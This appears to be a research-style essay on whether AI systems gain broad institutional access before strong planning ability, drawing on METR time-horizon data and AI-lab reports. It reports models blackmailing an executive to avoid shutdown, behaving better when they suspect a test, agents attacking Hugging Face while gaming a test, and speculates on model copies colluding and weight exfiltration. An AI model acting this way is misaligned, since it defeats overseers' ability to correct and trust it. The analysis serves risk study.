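The median fraud loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more took part. ACFE thinks this is probably due in part to a group's greater ability to get around controls, though large schemes may also need more people. A human fraudster who looks for accomplices risks approaching someone who reports him. Copies of a misaligned model would probably share the same goals, so they might cooperate without any persuasion. Separating duties between two copies may therefore not give a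 company the two independent judgments it gets from separating them between two people.

### A model that found a secret in the mail

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested how 16 AI models from several developers behaved as insiders with jobs in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model managed a company's email and had instructions to promote American industry. It learned from some emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a model that had a different goal, and from others that he was having an affair.

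Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a version adapted for two OpenAI models that had misunderstood the original, the rates were 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between goals, blackmail almost disappeared. Instructions not to use personal matters as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's rate, but only to 37%.

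Opening the mail was part of the model's job, so nobody would have considered it a security breach. But the researchers had made the situation unusually simple, with a small mailbox, an affair and a shutdown that were both easy to spot, and few other ways for the model to prevent its replacement. They knew of no such behavior in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was a test (7%).

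The high rates show that the models were willing to use what they had learned, but not that their plans would have worked. The test ended once the model had sent its threat, so it didn't measure how the executive would react. A real executive might have given in, or he might have confessed to his wife, forwarded the message to the security team and had the system switched off within minutes. The models knew his secret but little about his character. Even a failed blackmail attempt also reveals to the victim that the AI is misbehaving.

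Later Claude models did much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published with the model in September 2025, described rates of such behavior close to zero. But the model often remarked during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, its misbehavior increased in some tests. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognizing tests. Later models' training data may also have included accounts of the original test, which attracted wide press coverage.

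A harder version would test local knowledge as well as willingness. Researchers could scatter the relevant facts among tens of thousands of ordinary messages, include some people who would give in to a threat and others who would report it, and give the model the option of doing nothing. They could then see whether the model can tell these people apart, and whether it holds back when it can't.

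## Whether access or dangerous planning ability comes first

On a third view, between the optimistic and pessimistic cases, the danger depends mostly on whether AI systems gain wide access to institutions before or after they can plan well enough to misuse it. Planning ability here means skill at devising and carrying out long sequences of actions toward a goal in the real world. Jérôme Kerviel learned how his bank checked trades before he had a trading desk or anything to hide. AI systems might also gain access first, or they might become strong planners while they still know little about particular offices.

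### Four combinations

Access and planning ability both come in degrees, but a simple division shows what each combination implies for visible failures.

| | Weak planning | Strong planning |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow access** | Few failures, and small ones, because the AI can do little | Serious failures if the AI acts without the local facts, or none if it notices the gap and waits |
| **Broad access** | Many clumsy failures, cheap to correct | Few failures until a plan is well prepared |

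The chatbots of 2023 had narrow access and planned poorly. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied also planned poorly, but it had as much access to its team's files as a coworker would, so it made many mistakes. People learned from these mistakes that the agent was tactless, but not that an AI might have goals of its own. Broad access with weak planning therefore produces the most failures and probably the least useful warnings.

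Optimists are counting mainly on AI systems becoming strong planners while their access is still narrow. An AI in that position might attempt something ambitious and fail because it misjudged how an office works, as titotal expects of the most overconfident systems. A more careful AI would do its job well until somebody gave it more access.

If broad access comes first, dangerous planning ability could also arrive abruptly. A hospital might use a weak agent for two years, and then its vendor could replace the underlying model overnight while leaving the connectors, permissions and notes in place. The stronger planner would start with everything the weaker one had collected. A strong planner with narrow access has to gain more of it one organization at a time, through contracts and administrators, which gives people longer to notice a mistake.

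### An AI that would not blunder

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think gaps in an AI's knowledge give people little reason to feel safe. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone isn't the kind that makes clumsy mistakes and gives people a last chance to switch it off. They say any disaster that could serve as a warning would almost certainly come from a much less capable system.

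Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to misread such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to create a bioweapon, developers might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and ask for freedom to build AI that defends against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares note that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after covid-19, although scientists still dispute whether a laboratory leak caused it. titotal cited the September 11 attacks as evidence that people react strongly to killings. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States then toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to remove. They conclude that a warning helps only if people have already prepared the right response.

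Their claim about blunders is nearly true by definition, since an AI that people caught and switched off evidently couldn't defeat humanity. It leaves open how many weaker systems with harmful goals would come first, and how long that period would last. They made their claim about reactions in August 2025, when they described the response to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug."

An incident in July 2026 drew a larger response. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and the growth picked up after the company's response to the incident. This response was still far short of the halt Yudkowsky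 and Soares want.

### Whether such ability needs practice first

Yudkowsky and Soares's page doesn't explain how an AI would become so capable. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it couldn't do so in isolation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves inside a data center to get better at tests without getting comparably better at dealing with the world.

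The argument's first premise is that most skills require practice. Reed says that for most tasks, public text describes the work without recording the steps, so training on it is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently doesn't help if the text has no examples of the steps.

Reed doubts that simulation could fill the gap, because an AI can't judge its progress at a skill without some contact with the real thing. Even in coding, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. The reactions of customers or voters are even harder to simulate, since they don't exist until somebody acts. Reed compares this to spending weeks preparing a strategy for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, and finding after five minutes that the plan has no predictive value.

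An AI might instead perfect a method of continual learning in private, then learn everything it needed within moments of leaving the data center. Reed replies that its designers would need a wide range of real problems to tell which learning methods worked better.

If Reed is right, AI systems will need broad access before they can plan well in most fields. Reed considers this great news because progress would be slow and public. The implications for local knowledge are more mixed. People would see many failures while the systems practiced, but a system that had learned to plan by working in thousands of offices would also know a lot about those offices.

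Reed also makes an exception for coding, where the written code is itself a record of the task. Developers can collect more of this data from their own staff, and the same goes for some legal, marketing and communications work. An AI could therefore become very good at the work of an AI company without being used in a hospital. A plan that relied mainly on computers, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server, would draw on coding, the skill that is easiest to improve in private.

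### How long a task an AI can finish

METR publishes the best-known measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks. People and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and METR rates each task by how long people take. It then fits a curve to each model's success rates to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon.

Models have improved so fast that METR keeps running short of hard tasks. Its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that even an enlarged set was nearly saturated. METR later warned on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the enlarged set.

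In January, METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI models can finish had doubled every 131 days, or about 4.3 months, since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update for METR, included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

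A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week. The length of tasks AI systems can finish would therefore have to double between five and six times to go from a week to a year, which would take about 20 months. Over that time, the share of American firms using AI would rise by about ten percentage points at the pace the Census Bureau recorded, to roughly a third. If these trends continued, AI systems would be able to finish year-long tasks before most firms used AI.

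The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people who did the tasks would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

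A 50% chance of success is also too low for a plan that must not fail. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports from METR's data file that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. A curve that passes through both values is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/12)^0.6)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours. On this curve, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes or less. The curve may be inaccurate that far from 50%, and newer models do better, but the length of task a model can do reliably is clearly much shorter than the headline figure. People also don't see every failure, because an agent that checks its work may find a mistake first.

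### What these tasks leave out

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differ from real work. Software scores the results, which leaves little need for value judgments. None of the tasks involve cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. A secret plan against an organization would differ from these tasks on most of these points, because people could oppose it and a single mistake might expose it.

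A plan carried out through software would need the kind of technical persistence the benchmark measures, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers or threaten humanity. But the horizons measure only part of planning ability, perhaps the part that depends least on knowing particular people.

METR's November update included tasks that require more judgment, such as designing new tests for AI systems and scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But the best recent models reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" in designing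 tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Agents also do worse on real work at AI companies than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The usual extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. At METR's doubling rate, the real lengths would take about 18 months to grow 33-fold, but Naam finds that they are growing much more slowly.

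The growth may be slow partly because researchers give agents harder work as models improve. Still, the results broadly fit Reed's expectation that AI systems will improve fastest at work that software can check. A plan that depended on how an auditor reacts would rely on the systems' weaker skills.

### The strongest models work for their developers first

Developers use their best models before anyone else does. According to Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June. During those four months, the model could learn about Anthropic's internal workings but not about most customers.

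Four METR researchers later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, all three are better than any model the public has seen. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.)

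METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Staff who use these agents let them see a lot. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of OpenAI's figures, reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 25% at writing code for the software that serves models to users. They did best on some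 of the work likely to show them how the company trains its models and notices problems.

Anthropic's redactions suggest how sensitive such knowledge can be. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said revealing what is speeding up its AI development would give other developers a "roadmap." The AI agents that help with the research presumably handle some of this material every day.

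Systems at AI developers may therefore gain strong planning ability and deep access at the same time, while most other organizations still use weaker models or give AI only narrow access. But an AI working inside its developer would lack local knowledge of the governments, banks and suppliers that a larger plan might need.

Developers also know more about AI misbehavior than a hospital does and have more reason to look for it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, six people from METR are getting much the same access to Anthropic's offices and researchers as its own employees have. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have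 crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

People still make many of the decisions in this research. In OpenAI's interviews, specialists in safety and in post-training, the later stage of training, said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff generally thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions. One said he wasn't at all sure this would stay true for long.

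### What could change the order

AI systems that speed up AI research could improve at planning much faster than companies adopt them. After METR's assessment, Cotra, who now works there, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones notes that even people who worry about such risks mostly expect them in a few years, not months. If superintelligence did arrive within a year, strong AI planners would exist before most companies had decided which mailboxes to connect to them.

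Competition and learning from deployment would have the opposite effect. Patel argues that once models learn mainly from real use, a developer that kept its best model private for four months would lose four months of learning to a rival that released a weaker one. Developers would then release models sooner, which would shorten the period in which the strongest models can learn only about their developers through their work.

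Restrictions on release can lengthen that period. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit GPT-6 Astra's full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. This makes it harder for customers and the agents in their offices to carry out attacks, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading mail. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. A delayed release protects outside organizations, but the model keeps the same access to its developer unless the developer also restricts its own use.

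In September, after a series of incidents with its agents, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During such a pause, planning ability grows more slowly and the agents learn less about the company. But the interviews about GPT-6.2 Astra show that work on newer models had continued or resumed by November. A longer slowdown would need several companies to take part. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Anthropic's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

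Slow adoption keeps access narrow in many ordinary firms. If developers slowed down, those firms could connect more of their records to existing agents while planning ability stayed roughly constant. People would gain more experience of clumsy failures, but the next strong model would have more access when it arrived. To benefit fully from a slowdown, companies would have to use the time to remove unnecessary permissions and old notes.

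### How to tell which order is happening

Developers could publish when each model started work inside the company, when customers received it, and how many outside organizations' records it could open six months later. If the delay before wide outside access grew from one model to the next, planning ability would be getting further ahead of access, while a shrinking delay would mean access was catching up. Release dates alone wouldn't show this, because a customer can buy a strong model without connecting it to any records.

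Researchers could also test how much local knowledge matters as models improve. They could ask each new model to plan a theft at a simulated company, first with only public information and then with several years of the company's mail. People or other models would play the staff and decide how to react. The researchers would record how often each plan succeeded, how often a failed plan alerted someone, and how often the model declined to try.

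If the mail greatly helped even the newest models, it would matter a great deal whether access or dangerous planning ability came first. If the newest models did nearly as well without the mail, Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that a knowledge gap offers little protection. If all the models did badly even with the mail, planning would be the bottleneck, as Reed's argument implies, and companies that were already connecting their records would be giving AI systems access before the systems could plan dangerously.

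Real incidents provide weaker evidence. If access comes first, ordinary companies should see many small mistakes, then a sharp drop when a stronger model takes over the same accounts. If planning comes first, there should be fewer, more ambitious failures, in which an AI carries out a long series of steps but misjudges a particular organization. The attack on Hugging Face looks somewhat more like the second pattern, because hundreds of agents worked together and people still detected it. But it began in a test that encouraged hacking, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

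A drop in small mistakes after an upgrade would be as ambiguous as the good behavior after a correction that Christiano discussed. The company could test the new model by recreating the situations that led to the old mistakes in a sealed copy of its systems, including some where the agent seemed to have a safe opportunity to break a rule. The results would be hard to interpret if the new model recognized that it was in a copy.
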